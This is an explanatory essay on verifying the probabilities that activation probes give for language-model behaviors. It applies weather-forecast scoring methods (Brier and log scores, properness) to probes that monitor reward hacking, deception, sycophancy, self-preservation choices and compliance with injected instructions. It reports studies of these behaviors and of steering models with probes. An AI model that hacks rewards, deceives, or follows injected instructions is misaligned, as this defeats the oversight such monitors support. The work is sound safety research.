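# Verifying Probabilistic Forecasts of Model Behavior Made by Activation Probes

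## What a behavior probe forecasts, and how weather forecasts are checked

Forecast verification means judging forecasts by comparing them with what later happened. Meteorologists developed most of its methods, starting in the 1880s. The same methods might apply to forecasts that AI researchers have begun to make in the last few years with activation probes. An activation probe is a small program that uses a language model's internal state partway through a task to compute the probability that the model will go on to refuse a request, flatter the user, deceive or fail. A developer who wants to use a probe to halt bad responses early, or send them to a human reviewer, needs to know whether the behavior occurs about 30 percent of the time when the probe gives a probability of 30 percent, and whether the probe is more accurate than always forecasting the behavior's average rate.

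### Activations and probes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. In Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers.

Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual entries, yet simple statistics can often recover information from them. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

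p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one token position, w is the list of weights, and b is the constant. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each text for the behavior, and adjusts w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until p tends to be high where the behavior occurred and low elsewhere.

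Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to language models, training classifiers to tell from activations whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes can fail on inputs as simple as a negated sentence. A probe that fails this way may have learned a feature that merely accompanies truth in the training data. A probe for deception or refusal runs the same risk, so its performance on new cases matters more than how carefully it was built.

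### Detecting a behavior and forecasting one

Most probes are applied to text that may already contain the behavior. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built such a detector for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task). They fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained linear classifiers to tell the two copies' activations apart. The classifiers give a probability at every token as the model generates a response. The detector averages these probabilities over tokens and layers and flags the response if the average reaches 0.5.

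When the model answers directly, without written reasoning, that average covers the whole answer, so it can't be computed until there is nothing left to forecast. The training labels also record which copy of the model an activation came from, not whether the response contained a hack. A score of 0.7 therefore measures resemblance to the hacking copy, and nothing in the training ensures that 70 percent of responses with that score are hacks. Wilhelm and colleagues compared the monitor's yes-or-no flags with GPT-4o's verdicts on finished answers, which tests the flags but not the probabilities behind them. For the copies trained on at least some reward hacking, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

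Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, read activations at an earlier point, the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. They trained a linear probe on these activations to forecast whether the model would answer or abstain. The probe gave a forecast only when its confidence passed a threshold, which they had set on held-out data to make about 90 percent of its forecasts correct. It gave forecasts for 83 percent of cases in a mixture of malicious and harmless requests, but for only a little over 15 percent in one set of answerable and unanswerable questions. More than 90 percent of these forecasts were correct. In a related test on multiple-choice questions, probes placed in the first quarter of the question did barely better than chance.

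A probe that detects a behavior well may still forecast it poorly. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* that probes trained only on finished answers forecast poorly from the early part of a model's reasoning, and that probes trained on every step did better there. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) prefer the word "forecasting" for the forward-looking task in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, because "predicting" describes what any neural network does when it produces an output. Their forecaster is a retrained copy of the whole target model, far larger than a probe, but the term suits probes equally well.

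### One prefix, many futures

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one is sampled from that distribution. Two runs from the same text can therefore differ from the first word and lead to different behavior. Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt in six tests of behavior. Depending on the model and the test, between 23 and 88 percent of the prompts produced both outcomes. In one case, the model complied in seven of ten continuations when the response opened with "Okay, so I need to" and in four of ten when it opened with "Alright, so I need to", but with so few samples, chance alone could produce that difference.

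A few terms make this precise. A prefix is the text a model has read or written up to the moment of the forecast; a prompt is the shortest case. A rollout is one sampled continuation of a prefix, run to its end. If B(x, r) equals 1 when rollout r from prefix x shows the behavior and 0 when it does not, then the behavior rate is

θ(x) = Pr[B(x, r) = 1],

with r drawn at random under fixed sampling settings. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, define a model's "expected success rate" on a mathematics question in just this way. Nobody can observe θ directly. They estimated it as the share of correct answers among K rollouts, with K = 50 for their smaller models and K = 5 for a larger and costlier one.

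The rate depends on both the prefix and the sampling settings, so changing the sampling randomness, the formatting around the prompt or the length limit can shift it. It also changes as the model writes. For example, θ may start at 0.5, rise to 0.9 after the model writes a sentence leaning toward refusal, and reach exactly 1 once the model has refused, at which point the probe is detecting the refusal rather than forecasting it.

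### Three things to forecast

The most familiar forecast is the probability of a yes-or-no outcome for one rollout, such as a 30 percent chance that the response will contain a refusal once it is finished.

A probe can instead estimate θ itself. The number may well be the same, because the best probability for a single rollout is the behavior rate of its prefix, but the forecast is now compared with that rate rather than with one outcome. If θ is 0.5 and the probe outputs 0.5, the forecast matches the rate exactly, even though it differs by 0.5 from any single outcome, which must be 0 or 1. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained some probes on the success rate and others on a yes-or-no result. Their yes-or-no results came from rules such as a majority vote among five answers, or at least one correct answer in five, which are different events from the success of one sampled answer. A model with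 a success rate of 0.5 gets at least one of five attempts right about 97 percent of the time, so a probability that is right for one event can be badly wrong for the other.

The most informative forecast is a full distribution over θ, which can separate two situations that a single number merges. In the first, there is good evidence that a prompt produces refusals half the time. In the second, the prompt produces refusals either always or never, and the probe's evidence makes the two equally likely. Both situations give a 0.5 chance of refusal on the next rollout, but they differ when the model is run many times. Over ten rollouts, the chance of at least one refusal is 99.9 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

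A distribution can also cover some other quantity. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, had a model continue series of numbers, drew 100 samples for each series, and trained probes to output seven quantiles of the answers. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the answers falls. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, forecast the average activation over an answer the model had not yet written. Some of their forecasting models gave a single best guess, and others gave a distribution across rollouts. These distributions were too wide, with 1.3 to 2 times the variance of the real rollouts.

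### Finley's tornadoes

Weather services began issuing regular forecasts between 1850 and 1870. Disputes about their accuracy soon followed, but systematic checking received little attention before the 1880s. A set of tornado forecasts changed this, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts, usually twice a day, of whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favored tornadoes. He scored them as plain forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado".

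| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Of the 2,803 forecasts, 2,708 (96.6 percent) were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been correct 2,752 times, or 98.2 percent. Easy and hard forecasts count equally in the percentage correct. The same problem arises with any monitor for a rare behavior. If 1.8 percent of a model's responses are deceptive, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 98.2 percent of the time.

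Gilbert proposed a replacement that subtracts the hits expected by chance. If the 100 tornado forecasts had been unrelated to the 51 tornadoes over the 2,803 occasions, about 1.8 forecasts would have been hits. Gilbert's score subtracts this number from the hits and from the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast or observed, then divides the first result by the second. Finley scored 0.216, where 1 is perfect. Within months, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a measure on which Finley scored 0.523, and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed another on which he scored 0.142. All three measures are still in use under later names.

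Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, tested the table for statistical significance and likewise concluded that Finley had some real skill. The raw counts support this conclusion, since a tornado followed 28 percent of the "tornado" forecasts and 0.9 percent of the "no tornado" forecasts, against 1.8 percent overall. If Finley had issued those percentages instead of yes-or-no forecasts, his forecasts would have been clearly different from always forecasting "no tornado".

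Finley's observations had gaps too. He relied on more than 800 stations to report tornadoes, and he admitted that these were too few to cover the districts. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody saw. For language models, the corresponding problem is judge error, in which a person or program misjudges whether a rollout shows the behavior.

### Consistency, quality and value

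By the late twentieth century, meteorologists had dozens of scores for forecasts but had not agreed on their purpose. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. Quality is agreement between the forecast and what happened. Value is the benefit to people who make decisions with the forecast.

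A forecast is consistent when it matches the forecaster's private judgment. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 40 percent chance but announces 70 percent, because people complain more about unexpected rain than about unexpected dry weather, is being inconsistent. Murphy called leaving out uncertainty, as Finley did in his yes-or-no forecasts, "an extreme form of inconsistency" (quoted by Brown in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*). *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (Brooks and Doswell, 1996) notes that forecasters have full control over consistency, but outsiders can rarely check it because they don't know what the forecaster privately believes.

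The idea does not fit a probe well, because a probe has no private judgment behind its output. The closest equivalent is for the probe's developers to train it on an objective that rewards something other than the true probability, or to adjust its forecasts before anyone sees them, for example by raising every forecast to miss fewer cases. Outsiders can check for this more easily than they can check a meteorologist's private judgment, provided the developer lets them read the training code.

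Verification measures the quality of forecasts, which has several aspects, and forecasts can do well on one and badly on another. Brooks and Doswell give the example of a forecaster who predicts the yearly average high temperature every day. The errors cancel over a year, so the forecasts have no bias, but they don't help anyone decide what to wear on a given day. Similarly, a probe that outputs the average behavior rate for every prompt is unbiased but can't show which prompts are more likely to produce the behavior.

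High quality does not guarantee value. *Forecast verification*, the website of a World Meteorological Organization working group, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is excellent but helps nobody. A forecast can also score badly and still be useful. For example, a computer model may put thunderstorms in slightly the wrong places but still alert a human forecaster that storms are coming. The value of a probe's forecast depends on what a developer does with it and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

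### The atmosphere runs once

If the forecast for Tuesday is a 30 percent chance of rain, Tuesday's weather alone can neither confirm nor refute it. Meteorologists therefore collect all the days that received the same forecast and count how many were wet. If it rained on 30 percent of them, the forecasts pass this check as a group. We cannot tell from the count whether half of those days really had a 10 percent chance of rain and the other half 50 percent.

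The main difference between the two fields is that researchers can rerun a language model from the same prefix, which allows checks that meteorologists cannot make. Ten rollouts give ten outcomes for a single forecast, so prompts with rates of 0.10 and 0.50 begin to look different even if a probe gave both 0.30. Weather services also run their computer models many times, in ensemble forecasts, but those runs only simulate the atmosphere, whereas rerunning a language model repeats the system that the forecast is about.

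This advantage has two limits. First, the fraction of rollouts that show the behavior only roughly estimates the underlying rate, and the difference between them is sampling noise. Ten rollouts from a prefix with θ = 0.30 will commonly show the behavior anywhere from one to five times. Second, some situations are hard to repeat. An evaluator can restart the model after it has talked with a real customer or deleted a file, but restarting the model does not reset the customer or the file system. Unless the evaluator can simulate them well, each forecast has only one outcome, as a weather forecast does.

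### A running example

The calculations from here on use an invented data set. An evaluator takes 200 prompts and samples 10 rollouts from each, for a total of 2,000 outcomes. The base rate, which is the average of θ over the prompts, is 0.30. Weather forecasters call the corresponding long-run frequency climatology. The variance of θ across prompts is 0.12. Within a single prompt, the variance of outcomes across rollouts is θ(1 − θ), which averages 0.09 over the prompts.

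Those figures have to fit together. Write p for the base rate and E for an average over prompts. Then

- variance of θ across prompts = E[θ²] − p²
- average variance within prompts = E[θ] − E[θ²] = p − E[θ²]

The E[θ²] terms cancel in the sum, leaving p − p² = p(1 − p), the variance of one outcome from a randomly chosen prompt. Substituting the numbers gives 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21.

Many sets of behavior rates would produce these figures. One of the simplest has only three kinds of prompt:

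| Behavior rate θ | Number of prompts | (θ − 0.30)² | θ(1 − θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Average over the 200 prompts | | 0.12 | 0.09 |

All the variation within prompts comes from the 72 prompts whose outcome is a coin toss. The 0.12 comes from differences between prompts, which a probe could in principle read from the activations, and the 0.09 comes from random draws made after the forecast.

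The example also includes a probe that gives each prompt one probability and has a Brier score of 0.126. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better. On average, a forecaster who gave every prompt the base rate of 0.30 would score 0.21, and one who gave each prompt its exact θ would score 0.09.

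## Choosing a scoring rule for behavior probabilities

Besides the Brier score of 0.126, an evaluator could compute mean absolute error, accuracy, the log score and rank correlation from the example probe's 200 forecasts and 2,000 outcomes. These measures can rank two probes differently, and some give a better score to a probe that misstates the probabilities than to one that states them correctly.

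### Proper and strictly proper scores

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Let p be the forecast probability that a rollout will show the behavior, and let B be the outcome, 1 or 0 as before. Lower numbers are better here. If the behavior rate is θ, the expected score over many rollouts is

S(p, θ) = θ · S(p, 1) + (1 − θ) · S(p, 0).

The rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true rate, meaning S(θ, θ) ≤ S(p, θ) for every p and θ. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score, meaning the two sides are equal only when p = θ. Gneiting and Raftery give the same definitions in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), but for scores where higher is better, so they reverse the inequality. They trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

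The theory of proper scoring rules grew out of a worry that forecasters would misstate their beliefs to earn a better score. Developers who use an improper score to train or select a probe can unintentionally end up with one that gives wrong probabilities.

Properness also determines what a probe should output when it lacks the information to work out θ. Suppose several prefixes have different behavior rates but look the same to the probe, so it must give them all the same forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, prove a general result that under a strictly proper score, the best single forecast is the frequency of the behavior among all cases with the same input. Here, that frequency is the average θ of those prefixes, which the rest of this section calls the honest forecast.

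*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) examines an improper score that seismologists had used to rank forecasts, in which each forecaster's result depended on the other forecasts in the comparison. When the true probability was 0.001 and the reference forecast was 0.004, a forecast of 0 scored better on average than the correct forecast of 0.001. A leaderboard that scored probes against one another could have the same flaw.

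### The Brier score is strictly proper

The proof takes one line of algebra. The squared error (p − B)² equals (1 − p)² with probability θ and p² with probability 1 − θ, so its expected value is

θ(1 − p)² + (1 − θ)p² = p² − 2θp + θ = (p − θ)² + θ(1 − θ).

The forecast appears only in the first term, which is zero when p = θ and positive otherwise. The second term comes from the randomness of the rollouts, and no forecast can reduce it.

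In the running example, the second term averages 0.09 over the prompts. The probe's score is 0.126, so the mean squared distance between its forecasts and the behavior rates is 0.126 − 0.09 = 0.036. The square root, about 0.19, indicates roughly how far off a typical forecast is.

### The log score

The log score is −ln p if the behavior occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Its expected value is −θ ln p − (1 − θ) ln(1 − p), which has slope (p − θ) / (p(1 − p)) in p. The slope is negative below θ and positive above it, so the only minimum is at p = θ and the log score is strictly proper too. Many linear probes are already trained with it, because logistic regression, a common way to train them, minimizes the average log score on the training data.

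The two scores differ most when a forecast is confident and wrong:

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

If a probe gives the behavior a probability of 0 in just one rollout where it occurs, the probe's average log score over all 2,000 outcomes is infinite. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of people's forecasts on the website Good Judgment Open, used the Brier score and noted that a log score would have required adjusting the many forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. The formula for a linear probe never gives exactly 0 or 1, but rounding in the computer can produce these values.

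The usual remedy is to cap the forecasts, for example at 0.001 and 0.999. The choice of cap affects the result, since the penalty for the worst possible miss is 6.9 with that cap and 13.8 with a cap of one in a million. An evaluator should therefore set the cap before scoring, and the probe should use the same cap when deployed.

### Brier or log?

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. Suppose an event happens one time in ten. A constant forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.100, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.1125 for a constant forecast of 0.25. Jewson calls the forecast of 0 "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens regularly, whereas 0.25 is merely too high. The log score ranks the forecast of 0.25 above the forecast of 0.

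The result follows from the algebra above, because the Brier score depends on the distance between p and θ, and 0 is closer to θ than any forecast above 2θ. Serafini and colleagues make the same point with a true probability of 0.001, where a forecast of 0 beats every forecast above 0.002. They suggest the log score for alarm systems where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

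Jewson admits that the argument appeals to intuition. Whether the intuition is right depends on what people do with the forecasts. If a developer takes no action below 0.30, forecasts of 0 and 0.25 lead to the same decision. If the developer stops monitoring a type of prompt because the probe gives it 0, that forecast does far more harm than a forecast of 0.25 would.

Suppose a developer assigns a loss of 1 to interrupting a harmless response and a loss of 19 to letting a deceptive one through. If the probability of deception is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for interrupting and 19p for letting the response continue, so the developer should interrupt when p is above 0.05. Other losses give other thresholds. Gneiting and Raftery describe a theorem, due to Mark Schervish, that a proper score for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighted total of the losses at all possible thresholds. The Brier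 score weights every threshold equally, while the log score gives a threshold t the weight 1 / (t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01. A developer who would act on a 1 percent chance of deception therefore has good reason to look at the log score.

The log score also penalizes errors toward 0.5 less than equal errors away from it. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, compares forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. If θ is 0.8, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier score, 0.17, but their expected log scores are 0.526 and 0.545, so 0.7 does better. For a rare behavior, the log score therefore penalizes overstating the risk less than understating it by the same amount, and overstating is often the safer mistake for a monitor.

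A few cases can dominate an average log score, and some of them may be judge errors. If a probe gives a harmless response a 0.001 chance of being deceptive and the judge wrongly marks it as deceptive, that label adds 6.9 to the total, as much as ten forecasts of 0.5. Under the Brier score, it adds about 1, as much as four forecasts of 0.5.

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends always reporting the log score, partly because differences in it are easy to interpret. With base-2 logarithms, a one-bit advantage means that one probe assigned, on geometric average, twice as much probability to what happened as the other did. Du's other main objection is to scores that depend on the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur, but this matters little for yes-or-no forecasts, where the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other.

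Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Among forecasting websites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. For behavior probes, the Brier score is a sensible main measure because it stays finite and is directly linked to the distance from θ. The log score, with a stated cap, is worth adding where small probabilities matter. Evaluators should choose before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever score favors their own probe.

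### A test on four models and six behaviors

The forecasting experiment by Kortukov and colleagues used neither score. They studied four open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B. For each model they tested six behaviors, each with a yes-or-no outcome:

| Behavior | Task | Counted as 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | Two-option question | the model picks the smaller, immediate reward |
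| Wealth seeking | Two-option question | the model picks the option that favors its own gain |
| Survival instinct | Two-option question | the model picks self-preservation |
| Refusal | Harmful request | a judge model finds that the response gives substantial help |
| Prompt injection | Task with an extra instruction slipped in | the answer contains a string showing that the model followed the extra instruction |
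| Sycophancy | Online post whose author most readers thought was in the wrong | the model sides with the author |

The coding for refusal runs opposite to its name, so a forecast of 0.9 there means a 90 percent chance that the model complies.

The researchers split each of the ten responses per prompt into sentences. They treated the text up to the end of each sentence as a prefix and sampled ten rollouts from it, although their appendix lists 30 for the DeepSeek model. They labeled each prefix with the share of its rollouts that showed the behavior, which is a noisy estimate of θ. For each behavior, they trained a logistic regression probe on one layer's activations at the ends of sentences from 100 prompts and tested it on another 100.

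The first of the two reported measures was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the forecast and the observed share. It was typically 0.2 to 0.3 for the three multiple-choice behaviors and 0.1 to 0.2 for the other three. In all 24 combinations of model and behavior, the probe had a lower error than both baselines, a random forecast and a constant forecast of the data set's mean. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network usually lowered the error only slightly.

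The second measure was accuracy at a threshold, which counts a forecast as correct if it and the observed share are both above 0.5 or both at or below it. Accuracy ranged from 64 to 91 percent and was above 70 percent in 20 of the 24 combinations. The prefixes included sentences from the final answer, where the behavior may already be visible, so these results reflect some detection as well as forecasting.

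### What absolute error rewards

Absolute error looks like a gentler version of squared error, but it leads to different forecasts. Against a single outcome, its expected value is

θ(1 − p) + (1 − θ)p = θ + (1 − 2θ)p.

Expected absolute error is linear in the forecast p, so the forecast that minimizes it is 0 when the true probability θ is below 0.5 and 1 when θ is above 0.5. When θ is 0.30, a forecast of 0 has an expected error of 0.30, while the correct forecast has 0.42. In *Properization*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) therefore class absolute error on yes-or-no outcomes as improper.

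Kortukov and colleagues compared forecasts with the observed share of rollouts instead of with single outcomes, which removes part of the problem. If a probe could determine θ for every prefix, it would do best, sampling noise aside, by forecasting θ. The problem remains when the probe can't distinguish between prefixes and gives them the same forecast. Raising that forecast slightly increases the error for prefixes with lower rates and reduces it for prefixes with higher rates. The average absolute error is therefore lowest at the median rate, where the two groups are the same size, but the honest forecast is the mean rate.

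The honest forecast can differ greatly from the median rate. Suppose that 60 percent of a group of prefixes never produce the behavior, 40 percent always do, and the probe can't distinguish between them. The honest forecast for each prefix is 0.4, but the median rate is 0.

| Forecast for every prefix | Mean absolute error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

If a behavior has a 40 percent chance of occurring, a probe that forecasts 0 percent does better on average under absolute error than one that forecasts 40 percent, but much worse under the Brier score.

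The running example shows the same effect. Of the 200 prompts, 104 have a rate of 0, so the median rate is 0. Forecasting 0 for every prompt gives a mean absolute error of 0.300 against the true rates, and forecasting the base rate for every prompt gives 0.312. Their Brier scores are 0.30 and 0.21, respectively.

The data set's mean is therefore not always the hardest constant forecast to beat on absolute error. A constant forecast of 0 has an error equal to the average rate, and a constant forecast of 1 has an error equal to one minus that rate. In a separate test of steering, Kortukov and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b sought wealth in 7.7 percent of its ordinary responses and that QwQ-32B followed injected instructions in 86 percent. Always forecasting 0 for the first behavior would give an error of about 0.08, well below the 0.2 to 0.3 typical of multiple-choice behaviors. Always forecasting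 1 for the second would give an error of about 0.14, which is within the usual range for the other group. The comparison is rough because the rates come from a different set of runs and the ranges are not results for those two models alone. Even so, an error of 0.1 or 0.2 can be unimpressive when a behavior is very rare or very common.

### What accuracy at a threshold misses

For single outcomes, accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is proper. A forecast equal to the true rate θ predicts the more likely outcome, so no other forecast can have higher expected accuracy. Accuracy is not strictly proper, because every other forecast on the same side of the threshold does equally well. When θ is 0.02, a forecast of 0.45 is as accurate as a forecast of 0.02. Brehmer and Gneiting stress this distinction because some statistics blogs had called the measure improper, but they agree with its critics that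 it has serious limitations.

Kortukov and colleagues also apply the threshold to the observed share, which creates a further problem because the probe must then forecast what most rollouts from a prefix will do, rather than what the next one will do. Suppose the probe can't distinguish two kinds of prefix, 60 percent with θ = 0.4 and 40 percent with θ = 1. The honest forecast is the average rate, 0.64, which is above the 0.5 threshold. But only 40 percent of the prefixes have rates above 0.5, so that forecast is correct 40 percent of the time, while a forecast of 0.3 is correct 60 percent of the time. This version of the measure is therefore not even proper for the probability of the behavior.

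Like Finley's percentage correct, accuracy depends heavily on how common the behavior is. In the running example, 176 of the 200 prompts have a rate of 0.5 or less, so a probe that always forecast 0 would have an accuracy of 88 percent if the evaluator knew the true rates. That is close to the best result Kortukov and colleagues obtained, 91 percent for refusal, even though the probe would give every prompt the same forecast.

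Evaluators can avoid both problems without collecting new data, because the Brier score uses the same forecasts and rollout outcomes as mean absolute error.

### When ranking is enough

Two other common measures depend only on the order of the probabilities. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the behavior received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Spearman correlation measures how closely the ranking of prefixes by forecast agrees with their ranking by observed rate.

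AUROC and Spearman correlation depend only on the order of the forecasts. In the running example, a perfect probe would forecast 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three kinds of prompt. Its Brier score would be 0.09, and its AUROC would be about 0.92 because the coin-toss prompts make perfect separation impossible. A second probe that forecast 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for the same prompts would have the same AUROC and Spearman correlation. But its Brier score would be about 0.286, worse than the 0.21 for always forecasting the base rate, and anyone who took its forecasts literally would conclude that the behavior hardly ever happened.

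A safety team that has time to read 50 responses a day only needs a probe that ranks the 50 riskiest at the top. The team needs actual probabilities if it wants to interrupt every response with more than a 5 percent chance of deception, estimate how many deceptive responses to expect in a week, or compare the risk from two models.

Steering also depends only on the order of the forecasts. Kortukov and colleagues had a model write ten candidates for its next sentence, scored each with the small neural network probe rather than the linear one, kept the candidate with the highest or lowest forecast, and repeated this until the response was complete. For the DeepSeek model, choosing the lowest forecasts cut the myopic-reward rate from 46.2 percent to 5.1 percent, and choosing the highest raised it to 88.9 percent. This is good evidence that the probe's forecasts carry information about future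 behavior, despite the faults of absolute error. But halving every forecast would have led to the same choices, so the result doesn't show that a forecast of 0.3 corresponds to a 30 percent chance.

Even for ranking, the evaluator has to compare the right cases. Steering depends on how the probe ranks candidate sentences within one response, while an AUROC computed over a whole data set mostly compares prefixes from different prompts. A probe could get a high AUROC by recognizing risky prompts, yet be unable to tell which of ten candidate next sentences makes the behavior most likely.

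## Collecting labels and correcting for their noise

The scores above treat each outcome as a 1 or 0. An evaluator produces these outcomes by defining the behavior, sampling rollouts and having a person or program judge each one. Some of these steps change the behavior rate θ that the probe should forecast, while others only add errors to the evaluator's estimate of θ. The evaluator can remove part of those errors afterward with arithmetic.

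### Defining the behavior

The definition has to assign a 1 or a 0 to every finished rollout, and small changes in its wording can change the label. When Kortukov and colleagues tested sycophancy with posts from an online forum, they counted a response as sycophantic if it contained "NTA", the forum's abbreviation for a verdict in the poster's favor, and as not sycophantic if it contained "YTA" instead. Read literally, this rule also labels a response sycophantic when it mentions NTA only to reject it.

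The sample response in their appendix gives the verdict YTA, but the caption labels it sycophantic, which is the reverse of the stated rule. The error may be only in the caption. But if a data set's labels were reversed in the same way, an excellent probe would score worse than guessing, so an evaluator should read a few dozen labeled rollouts before scoring a probe.

A label can also cover more than its name suggests. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sampled rollouts from many points along incorrect solutions to hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 reasoning models. They counted a rollout as a success if its final answer was correct, even if the argument was invalid, so a probe trained on these labels forecasts correct answers rather than sound reasoning.

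### Sampling settings

θ depends on the sampling settings, so the rollouts should use the same settings as deployment. Lugoloobi and colleagues used a temperature (which controls how random the token choices are) of 1.0 for one model, 0.6 or 0.7 for several others, and 0.2 for two coding models. Differences in success rate between these models may partly reflect the settings.

Subhnil and colleagues mixed two settings within one label, as they point out themselves. Each group of K rollouts contained one greedy rollout, in which the model always takes the most probable token, and K − 1 rollouts at a temperature of 0.7. If G is the greedy outcome and θ is the rate at 0.7, the expected share of successes is

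[G + (K − 1)θ] / K,

which changes with K. For θ = 0.1 and a successful greedy rollout, it is 0.21 with 8 rollouts and 0.16 with 16.

Greedy rollouts also don't always repeat exactly. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that changing the numerical precision, or the number of requests processed together, changes some of the tokens that greedy decoding picks. An evaluator should therefore save the exact settings with the rollouts. Subhnil and colleagues could not recover the random seed or the stopping rules for their rollouts, and they had not kept the script that generated them. As a result, anyone adding rollouts to their labels could not be sure of sampling from the same distribution.

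### Unfinished and unreadable rollouts

Some rollouts hit a length limit before the behavior can appear, and others end in a form the judge can't parse. Subhnil and colleagues capped each rollout at 4,096 tokens, although the original solutions had a budget of about 16,000. A continuation that needed 5,000 tokens could not reach its answer, so the measured success rates may be too low for long problems. Their grader also marked unparseable answers as incorrect, and these made up nearly 3,000 of the larger model's incorrect solutions. Removing them did not change the main finding.

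Counting a missing outcome as 0 is convenient but hard to defend for a safety monitor. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, used three judges and left out any response on which too few of them agreed, warning that "a missing label is not a nonviolation". However, leaving responses out means that the measured rate applies only to responses the judges could label. If refusals are short and harmful answers are long, a length limit removes mostly harmful answers.

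An evaluator can measure how much missing outcomes matter by computing the rate twice, counting them all as 0 and then all as 1. When Kortukov and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b toward wealth seeking, they discarded 18 percent of the responses for not following the answer format. Of the rest, 25.3 percent were wealth-seeking, so the rate among all responses could be anywhere from 21 to 39 percent. If the range is wide, the evaluator should raise the length limit or improve the parser before comparing probes.

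### How many prompts and how many rollouts

One rollout per prompt is enough to estimate a probe's average Brier score. The expected squared error against a single outcome is (p − θ)² + θ(1 − θ), as derived earlier, and averaging over many prompts brings the measured score close to the average of this sum. But one rollout per prompt is not enough to separate the two terms. A score of 0.126 could come from a perfect probe on unpredictable prompts or from a poor probe on prompts that always give the same outcome.

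A second rollout from the same prefix makes the separation possible. The two rollouts disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so half the share of disagreeing pairs estimates the average of θ(1 − θ). In the running example, about 18 percent of pairs would disagree, which gives the within-prompt outcome variance of 0.09.

Beyond two rollouts per prompt, the best way to divide a fixed budget depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the prompts are drawn at random from a larger population, the variance of the estimated base rate is (0.12 + 0.09/K) / N for N prompts with K rollouts each. The table compares four ways to divide 2,000 rollouts.

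| Prompts N | Rollouts per prompt K | Standard error of the base rate | Standard error of one prompt's rate when θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
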